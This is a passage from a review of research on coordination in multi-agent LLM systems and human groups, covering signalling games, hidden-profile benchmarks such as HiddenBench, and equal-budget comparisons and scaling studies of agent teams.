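However, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that strong models can fail in a much simpler game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off for free as a signal, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

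Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability $p$, signalling earns

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which exceeds 5 only when $p$ is above 3/4. Two strangers have no such assurance, so Alice should remove the wall. Gemini 3 Pro instead reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the "natural convention" was that "on" meant dog.

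The agents did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Giving both agents the same written principles for coordinating with strangers did help, and they then consistently took the safe 5 points.

The two papers share two authors, and their results are compatible. Agents that wrote programs in the earlier experiments had only one attempt, and Chirra and colleagues' tests suggest that repeated revision is essential for consistently good cross-play. The kitchen game also gives two strangers a layout to reason from, while in the light bulb game nothing connects the bulb to a cat. An agent that is good at finding a sensible convention in the first game can still fail to notice that the second has none.

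### Who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also tried mixed pairs in their mazes. The table shows mean progress, which is 1 when the pair reaches the goal.

| Opens the dialogue | Replies | Mean progress |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grok-3-mini | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 |

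Pairs did better when the stronger model spoke first. In one dialogue, GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a step to the right, and o3 agreed and continued one step at a time instead of listing its whole map, as it did when it spoke first. The last two rows are a mild version of agents A and B, since Flash-Lite scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 when each was paired with a copy of itself. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

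Even when o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model then replaced it, the pair did much better than two weak agents on their own. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the weak agents had already talked. o3 saw only half of the map, so it could not dictate a route, but its opening message typically listed every cell it could see, which gave its partner the complete map. The gain may come as much from this list as from a better style of conversation.

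The odds of a dispute are about 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. This can be a weakness when one partner has misread the map. Grok-3-mini did well with weaker partners partly because it argued with them. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly reported a wall, Grok-3-mini pointed out that Gemini's own map showed a clear path, and Gemini corrected itself.

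### Why mixed teams can gain and lose at once

Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams, each combining three models, in the hardest setting of ALEM, their survival world. They compared each team's scores with the average its three models got when each played in a team made up only of copies of itself. On average, the mixed teams scored 1.1 percentage points higher on base tasks and 3.3 points lower on coordination.

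This may happen because different models misunderstand each other, but the same pattern would appear even if they understood each other perfectly. Suppose a strong agent does its part of a task 80% of the time and a weak agent does its part 20% of the time, independently.

| | Two strong | Two weak | Average of the two | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 96% | 36% | 66% | 84% |
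| Both must succeed | 64% | 4% | 34% | 16% |

The mixed pair beats the average when only one agent needs to succeed and falls below it when both must. ALEM credits the team with an achievement if any agent unlocks it, and many of its coordination tasks need two or three agents. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the models hindered each other.

Role assignment can also affect how well a team coordinates. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the roles rotated and Gemini became the miner. Both scores are below the 11.9% average for teams made up of copies of one model. Tessera and colleagues regard the results from the six teams as only initial evidence.

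### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of a model that easily match each other's choices can also choose the same action when they need to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, several small models scored below −0.5 in games that required different choices, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome and 0 is the Nash baseline. The two strongest models did well in these games too.

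In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that collect balls without exchanging messages. An agent can take some balls only by acting alone, and others only with its partner. When the agents had to pick different balls, they often chose the same one, then both switched and again picked the same ball. Naming one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names don't determine who should take which ball.

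Nor is randomness a reliable cure. If $N$ agents choose independently among $K$ targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{n}{K}\right).$$

Two agents that choose at random among eight balls pick different ones 87.5% of the time, but five agents that choose at random among five jobs all pick different ones less than 4% of the time. Random choice also works badly when the agents must agree, since two agents choosing among eight balls pick the same one only 12.5% of the time.

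Asking each agent to predict what its partner would do also worked poorly. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to match, which they could do anyway, but only about 30% accurate when they had to differ. Yuan and colleagues then told the agents to work out a division of labour for the whole team from what both could see, and to take the part that went with their role. This raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. Similarity helps with this method because agents that reason alike tend to arrive at the same division.

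The collisions in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) happened in more realistic work. Thirty agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random from the thirty would therefore share a name at least

$$\frac{18 \times 17}{30 \times 29} \approx 35\%$$

of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Those with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

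The matching branch names are good evidence that the agents were similar, since no agent gained by choosing the same name as another. The flooded queue is weaker evidence. Each agent improves its own chances by asking more often, so even quite different agents might have flooded it. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run Claude.

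Using several models doesn't guarantee the right kind of variety, though. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with four older models in a game like Riedl's, where everyone's numbers have to add up to a hidden target. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number throughout a game when they were told the size of the error, so fewer people were adjusting at once. No model ever did this, and groups that mixed models kept switching too. With two or three players, mixed groups needed 13.8 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for groups of one model and 4.3 for people.

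### Who belongs in the partner pool?

An agent's average score depends on which partners it is tested with. If a fraction $p$ of the partners are copies of A and the rest are copies of B, agent A averages $2 + 8p$. It beats agent C, which always scores 7, only if $p$ is above 62.5%. The researcher's choice of partners can therefore determine which agent ranks higher, even unintentionally.

Real rankings change in the same way when the partners change. In *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded 89% of the time with partners that adapted to it and had similar abilities, compared with 82% for an agent trained for the task. When the partners' abilities differed, the language-model agent succeeded only 33% of the time, and the trained agent 77%. A single partner can also affect the average score. Removing the worst of twelve agents from one of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi pools raised the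 average cross-play score from 17.65 to 21.09.

Many studies use agents from other runs of the same training method as partners, because they are easy to produce. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent that can't coordinate with these partners is unlikely to work with people. Success with them is much weaker evidence that an agent will work with people. Their self-play bot scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, but 9.15 with members of a board game club.

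Chirra and colleagues found that results in Hanabi can vary widely with the choice of partner. Some of their partners learned from records of human games, while another, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows a written set of conventions popular among human players.

| Agent | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training, which keeps play varied | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
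| Off-Belief Learning, which limits what agents read into past moves | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

A different agent scores highest in each column. Off-Belief Learning and Claude Fable 5.1 score about equally well with the bots trained on human games, but nearly ten points apart with the Will-Hanabi bot. Fable scores more than five points higher with that bot when it can read the conventions, as human players often do before a game together.

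Some researchers build a varied pool of test partners by changing seeds, network designs and training methods. Chirra and colleagues object that variety alone doesn't make the pool resemble the partners an agent will meet. A fair pool therefore has to reflect the agent's intended use. If a company runs only copies of one model, self-play is the relevant test. An agent that will deal with the public needs to be tested with humans and other companies' models, weighted by how often it is likely to meet them. Since those weights are guesswork, researchers should publish the score for every pair, including the worst, so readers can apply their own weights.

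## Pooling information that is spread across a group

Even partners who work well together can make a bad decision when they face a hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and only one member knows each fact that would correct the mistake.

### Four interviewers and two candidates

Suppose four interviewers have to hire either Ruth or Sam, and every strength counts equally.

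| Strength | Who knows about it |
|---|---|
| Sam has ten years' experience | All four |
| Sam has glowing references | All four |
| Sam can start on Monday | All four |
| Ruth has the right degree | All four |
| Ruth rescued a failing project | Interviewer 1 |
| Ruth speaks the main client's language | Interviewer 2 |
| Ruth trained most of her current team | Interviewer 3 |
| Ruth has managed a larger budget | Interviewer 4 |

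Each of the four interviewers knows of three strengths for Sam and two for Ruth, so they all arrive preferring Sam. Together, they know of three strengths for Sam but five for Ruth.

The interviewers don't have to share everything to choose correctly. If one interviewer reveals a private fact about Ruth, the other three see a tie. After a second interviewer does so, the two who haven't spoken prefer Ruth, and the two who have spoken see a tie. After a third does so, all four prefer Ruth.

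Discussions often don't get that far. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, point out that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each interviewer mentions any given fact with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$, and a private one with probability 0.3. The chance that at least three of Ruth's four private strengths come up is

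$$4 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7 + 0.3^4 \approx 0.08.$$

The panel would usually fail even if every member were perfectly fair. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer, which makes failure more likely.

### Student elections

To test this, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four good points each. When every student read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The experimenters warned these students that others might have information they lacked, yet only 18% of the groups chose A.

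Discussion tended to strengthen the students' first impressions. In the version that steered everyone towards B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards, and support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Seven groups with split facts chose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so the number of supporters may have decided the outcome rather than the pooling of facts.

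Later experiments support this finding. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

### Hearing a fact and acting on it

The basic measure is group accuracy, which researchers calculate as either the share of members who end up choosing the right option or the share of groups in which a majority does. If exactly two of the four members in every group choose the right option, accuracy is 50% by the first method and zero by the second.

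Either figure needs a ceiling for comparison, usually the accuracy of one person or agent who has all the facts. It also helps to know how members would have voted before the discussion. The share of the possible gain that a group achieves is then

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after discussion} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy with all the facts} - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

Two further measures help locate a failure: the share of decisive facts that members mention, and the share that change somebody's vote. If the interviewers mention three of Ruth's four private strengths but only one of those changes a vote, the shares are 75% and 25%.

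Groups that mention more of their private facts tend to make better decisions. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with the extent to which groups pooled their private facts, but at only 0.25 with the extent to which discussion concentrated on those facts. A panel that mentions all of Ruth's strengths but also praises Sam's references twenty times does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Similarly, in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three picked the winner of a teaching award, and only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

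A facilitator can bring out more of these facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups without a facilitator disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the right candidate. Groups disclosed 2.3 when a language model facilitated the group as a whole. They disclosed 1.9 when it facilitated members individually, which was not significantly more than without a facilitator.

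But people often ignore decisive facts even after hearing them. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion record that contained every fact. They still rarely found the right answer. Faulmüller and three co-authors estimated in 2010 that almost half of all groups would fail even if they shared all their information, because members judge new facts in light of their existing preferences.

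The order of discussion also matters. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of the groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved the problem, compared with 7% of those that stated their preferences first.

With AI agents, researchers can record each agent's private answer as well as the one it gives the group. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives both answers every round, along with the label of one document to share. Researchers can then tell whether an agent never saw the decisive document, saw it but kept its private answer, or changed its private answer without telling the group.

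### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. They adapted five from human experiments, wrote three themselves and had GPT-4.1 write the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share.

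In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. Two other facts, that a truck is heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a fire is blocking the truck, together rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Unlike Ruth's strengths, which obviously count in her favour, a fact about a truck may seem irrelevant to the only agent that knows it.

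Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now more than a year old. Groups averaged 30.1%, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone.

They also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of possible gain |
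|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 used a full set of facts better than people did but was worse at assembling one, perhaps partly because nobody told the agents that their facts differed. An agent has little reason to mention facts it assumes everyone has. Telling GPT-4.1 about the difference raised its score from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling it to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The standard instructions were also to write only one or two sentences per message, which may have discouraged the agents from sharing everything.

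To find out whether the agents failed to mention facts or failed to use them, the researchers changed how groups worked on 18 of the tasks. In one version, a "secretary" agent summarised the discussion after every round. In another, agents spent two rounds sharing one or two facts each and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then weighed the evidence and voted. In a third, every agent had to share all its facts at the start.

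| Change | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Reveal everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents can use facts once they have them but fail to bring them out. The last row is good evidence that agents can use the facts they have, but it doesn't show that a fact would still change votes if it came up after the group had settled on an answer. The secretary's effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash complicates the claim that the failure lies in bringing facts out. A secretary can summarise only what somebody has already mentioned, so either the group had been overlooking facts it had heard, or the summaries made agents notice what was missing and add it.

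The scores in the first row are oddly low, given that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark and GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 tasks for four agents. The researchers drew 15 of the 18 tasks at random, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some other part of the set-up probably changed, and the gains from the remedies may be smaller on the whole benchmark.

A remedy that helps one model can harm another. On the three tasks that the people also did, making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Exchanging facts is more dependable. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups whose members forward their private facts can beat independent agents with the same token budget. Under Han's routing rules, scattered clues likewise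 reach whoever decides.

GPT-4.1 groups also gained less from discussion as they grew. Discussion added 34.8 percentage points to accuracy with three agents and 0.6 points with seven. This trend is uncertain because most group sizes were tested on only five to seven tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

### Stronger models do much better

Li and colleagues report that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicts how well groups of that model perform. This accuracy is a poor predictor partly because most of the strongest models score above 80%, which makes them hard to tell apart. General capability may still affect group performance.

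Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 suggest that AI agents make much worse decisions when information is spread across a group than when one agent has all of it. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 runs per model. A run counted as a success if most of the group voted for the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts succeeded nearly 100% of the time, whichever model it ran on.

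If four agents voted by coin toss, a majority would choose the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Most of the weaker models' range is below that, so the shared facts misled them as intended, and discussion did little to correct the error.

The gap is much smaller for Mythos 5. If the solo ceiling is 100%, the relative coordination cost is about 0.15 for Mythos 5 and between 0.64 and 0.83 for the rest. The margin of error on Mythos 5's 85% is about 3.5 percentage points with 400 runs, too small to explain its 15-point gap.

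Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but the big jump comes from a single model, and models differ in their training as well as their general capability. The results also cover only votes, so they don't show whether the weaker models never shared their private facts or mentioned them but didn't pursue them.

### A scout who lies

Good group judgment also requires agents to reject false information. Anthropic tested this separately with one listener and four scripted scouts. The listener made 10 to 15 decisions per run, such as which of two routes to take, and knew only what the scouts reported. One scout lied at a fixed rate, in ways that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

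Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. One averages all the scouts' reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, another Anthropic line, fell to 62%.

Newer models also recovered more of the gap between the score from trusting everyone and the score from a perfect strategy. For example, if trusting everyone scored 60% and a perfect strategy scored 90%, a model that scored 85% would have recovered $25/30 \approx 83\%$ of the gap.

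### Why more trust fixes one problem and worsens the other

In a hidden profile, agents often have to believe one colleague over an apparent consensus, but when a scout lies, they have to disbelieve one source that the others contradict. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting to fix the first problem makes the second worse.

Suppose a listener accepts lone claims with probability $t$, whether or not they are true, and a fraction $h$ of them are true. The listener then judges correctly with probability

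$$ht + (1-h)(1-t).$$

If more than half of the claims are true, the best policy is to accept them all, and if fewer than half are, the best policy is to reject them all. In an ordinary hidden profile every private fact is true, so complete trust is ideal. It would be disastrous if the lone claims usually came from a liar. (Trust also helps only with facts that somebody mentions.)

A good listener accepts true claims more often than false ones. The three listeners below are invented, and their overall scores assume equal numbers of true and false claims.

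| Listener | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Sceptical | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Discerning | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The discerning listener has the best judgment, but the trusting listener would score highest on a test with only true claims, and the sceptical listener on a test with only false ones.

Group members can be more discerning by checking whether a claim contradicts other people's facts or only their conclusion. News that Ruth rescued a failing project may make Sam's supporters reconsider their choice, but it is compatible with everything they know about him. A scout who reports a clear road when two others have seen a traffic jam is contradicting their facts. This check works only where sources overlap, so if an interviewer invented the story about Ruth's project, the others could not tell.

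Mythos 5 scored about 85% in both of Anthropic's tests, so greater trust alone can't explain its success. But one test used a group of copies and the other used a single listener with scripted sources. A combined test could give four agents private facts that partly overlap and have one agent invent a fact in some runs. Researchers could then measure how often the same group accepts true private facts and invented ones.

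## When a team beats its members at equal cost

A group that pools its facts can find an answer that none of its members could find alone. But four agents do more work than one, and extra work can raise a score without any teamwork. To tell whether teamwork helped, we need to compare the group with the same agents working separately at the same total cost.

### Process loss

Psychologists met this problem with human groups. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, argued that a group's results depend on its task, its members' resources and motivation, and how they coordinate. In 1972 he expressed his view as a formula:

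$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process loss}.$$

A group's potential is what its members could achieve if they combined their efforts perfectly, and process loss is how far they fall short of it because they don't. According to *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks*, Steiner thought that groups could hardly ever reach their potential.

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, give an invented example in which people pull 100 kg on average when alone and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups pull more than the average individual, but almost three quarters less than their potential of 400 kg.

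Adding up the members' results makes sense for pulling weights but not for every task. Steiner distinguished several types of task, and these three are the most studied.

| Type of task | Example | Potential of the group | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a weight | Sum of the members' results | Rises steadily |
| Disjunctive | Solving a problem, where one right answer is enough | Best member's result | Rises, but by less each time |
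| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain roped together | Weakest member's result | Falls |

If each member succeeds half the time, a group of three has a potential of $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ on a disjunctive task and $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ on a conjunctive task.

To measure the potential, researchers use nominal groups, in which people work alone and the researchers combine their results. In brainstorming experiments, they merge the separate lists of ideas and delete duplicates. Real groups nearly always produce fewer ideas than nominal ones, mainly because only one person can speak at a time. Groups also lose potential by ignoring a member who is right. In a 1954 study of air force crews, groups rejected the correct answer one time in ten when the pilot had it and one time in three when the lower-ranking gunner did.

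The formula's result depends on how we define the potential. In a hidden profile, every member alone prefers the wrong option, so the best member's score is close to zero. If that score is the potential, a group that chooses correctly 60% of the time exceeds it by about 60 points. If the potential is instead the score of one person with all the facts, which may be near 100%, the same group has a process loss of about 40 points. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck define the potential by the best way of combining the members' separate contributions, so in their scheme coordination can only cause losses. They note that other researchers dispute this and allow for gains.

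### The equal-budget ladder

For AI agents, the cost of separate work is easy to measure. He and colleagues use it in what they call the equal-budget ladder. If a group uses $k$ tokens and one independent agent uses $c_1$ on average, the group's budget would pay for

$$n_B = \frac{k}{c_1}$$

independent agents. A group that uses 12,000 tokens, when one agent uses 4,000, has a budget of three agents. The ladder has three levels, and a group has to pass them in order:

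1. The group is more accurate than one agent.
2. It is more accurate than a majority vote of $n_B$ independent agents.
3. It exceeds their pass@n, the probability that at least one of them is correct.

Suppose that one agent is right 40% of the time, the budget is three agents, and agents that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. The vote is right when at least two of the three are right:

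$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352.$$

At least one of them is right with probability

$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784.$$

A group that scores 0.60 beats a single agent and the vote but not pass@3, so it reaches level 2. The vote does worse than a single agent here because most of the voters are usually wrong. If the wrong answers all differed and a random draw settled ties, the vote would score 0.496, still below 0.60.

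These figures also assume that every question is equally hard. If the agent instead always solves the same 40% of questions and never solves the rest, three attempts are no better than one, and pass@3 is 0.40. A group at 0.60 would then reach level 3. He and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of success, $p_x$, separately for each question $x$, and average:

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[(1-p_x)^n\right].$$

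Level 3 is strong evidence of useful interaction because no way of choosing among independent answers can reach it. A majority vote, a preference for the most confident agent and even a flawless judge who reads every agent's reasoning all have to pick one of the answers on the table. If none of those is right, the choice is wrong. A group that exceeds pass@n must therefore have found right answers that its members would not have found separately. (A judge who combines several attempts into a new answer is no longer just choosing, and can exceed the limit.)

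Failing to reach level 3 is much weaker evidence against a team. Pass@n counts a question as solved even if nobody could tell which answer was right. With a proof checker or good software tests, someone can achieve that score by making many attempts and keeping the one that passes. Hiring decisions have no such check, so a group at level 2 may be the best available option.

The ladder also doesn't compare the team with one agent that uses the whole budget to think for longer. Such an agent might do better than the many separate attempts of normal length that the ladder uses, so a team that passes all three levels could still lose to it.

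### Shared and split information

The results of He and colleagues depend mainly on whether the agents start with the same information. The table shows results for groups of four agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every agent sees the full question. In HiddenBench, the set of hidden profiles described earlier, each agent holds some of the facts. DocSweep spreads the answer over a collection of documents too large for any one agent to read.

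| Test | How the group works | Accuracy | Budget in agents | Pass@n at that budget | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Shared message board | 90.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Two rounds of debate | 89.9% | 4.2 | 94.8% | 0 |
| HiddenBench | Shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% | 2 |
| HiddenBench | Two rounds of debate | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% | 2 |
| HiddenBench | Agents forward only their private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% | 3 |
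| DocSweep | Agents organise themselves | 20.0% | 4.9 | 17.4% | 2 |
| DocSweep | Three assigned readers, one agent to combine | 93.0% | 4.6 | 17.1% | 3 |

On the science questions, the groups did not beat even a single agent. Similarly, three published methods for organising teams never beat the vote on six benchmarks where a smaller model was used and every agent had the same information. When every agent already has the evidence, a message mostly repeats what its reader knows, and a confident majority may persuade the one correct agent to change its answer.

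When the facts were split among the agents, forwarding the facts themselves worked much better than debating and used fewer tokens. In debates, agents mostly passed on conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and the others adopted them.

Level 3 is easier to reach on HiddenBench, though, because an independent agent has only its own share of the facts and usually picks the decoy. One agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%, almost the same as the 95.9% of the fact-forwarding groups. The groups had nearly overcome the disadvantage of split information, but this doesn't show that splitting it was a good idea.

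In another HiddenBench experiment, process loss shows up as extra tokens. Each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact and became a hub. Letting agents transfer allowances raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, but the groups used as many tokens as 21 independent agents, and about two thirds of those tokens went to negotiating and waiting. When the researchers appointed the hub in advance, accuracy was 86.3% and the groups used only about as many tokens as 11 independent agents.

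### A test on 260 set-ups

Science questions and hidden profiles require little action. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks that require many steps, such as fixing software bugs. It is the published version of the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the study of 260 set-ups mentioned earlier. Most of the figures below come from the preprint, which gives more detail.

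The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. Agents in an independent team never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Agents in a decentralised team debate as equals. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can message each other. The table shows a single agent's average score, then the relative change from that score in the best and worst kinds of team.

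| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The 80.8% gain means the average score on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In that task, the orchestrator could ask one agent to read the news, another to read company filings and a third to study operations. The crafting task doesn't divide this way. A single agent can look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. Teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

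Independent teams did worst on every task except the command-line ones, but this is not a fair test of independent work because nobody took a vote or selected the best attempt. The study therefore lacks the second and third levels of the ladder.

### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents is unlikely to help once one agent alone performs well enough, and the preprint puts this threshold at about 45%. The figure comes from a statistical model in which the effect of more agents is proportional to

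$$0.040 - 0.236z,$$

where $z$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at $z = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, or about 45% correct. But the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

On the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). However, each score came from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. Noise this large can produce an apparent ceiling by itself, because a model that gets lucky when working alone is more likely to score above the threshold, and its team is then more likely to look worse by comparison.

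The evidence for the ceiling also weakens after accounting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. With that adjustment, the 0.236 is no longer a confirmed effect in the preprint. The link between higher single-agent scores and higher team scores remains significant, but it is unsurprising and doesn't show that the benefit of teamwork fades. Office tasks are an exception to the rule, since single agents scored 62.9% and debating teams did slightly better. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a set-up, not a universal principle.

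### Errors that multiply, and how well the model fits

The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' logs and estimate how much extra work the team's errors caused, so 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The preprint also reports a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Overall, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

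The log-based measure predicted performance only in combination with the single agent's score. Amplified errors did more harm where one agent alone would have done well. This effect remained significant after the adjustment for similar results within a benchmark ($p = 0.030$), but not after a separate correction for testing 19 effects at once.

The full statistical model accounts for 37.3% of the variation in scores on data it was not fitted to, or 41.3% with a better measure of capability. A simpler model that uses only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little to predictions of the score. The full model is more useful for choosing between set-ups. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, against 20% for a random guess.

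The token budgets may also not have been equal. The preprint reports that every set-up used about 4,800 tokens per attempt, but also that single agents had five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams, despite almost identical success rates (46.6% and 45.2%). Both claims can't be right if they count the same tokens. Perhaps the limits were equal but actual use was not, in which case the teams' gains are less impressive than they look.

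### How much faster a team can be

A team may be worth having even if its work is no better, because it finishes sooner. Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers with many processors, limits how much sooner. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be divided among $s$ workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the work speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours can be divided among several agents. Five agents need one hour for the sequential part and $9/5 = 1.8$ hours for the rest, so they finish in 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. Adding more agents can never bring the time below one hour. If only half of the job can be divided, five agents are 1.67 times as fast as one, and a thousand agents are not quite twice as fast.

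*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five coding agents. Each project had 20 small programming jobs. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain in which each job needed the previous one. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The teams ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

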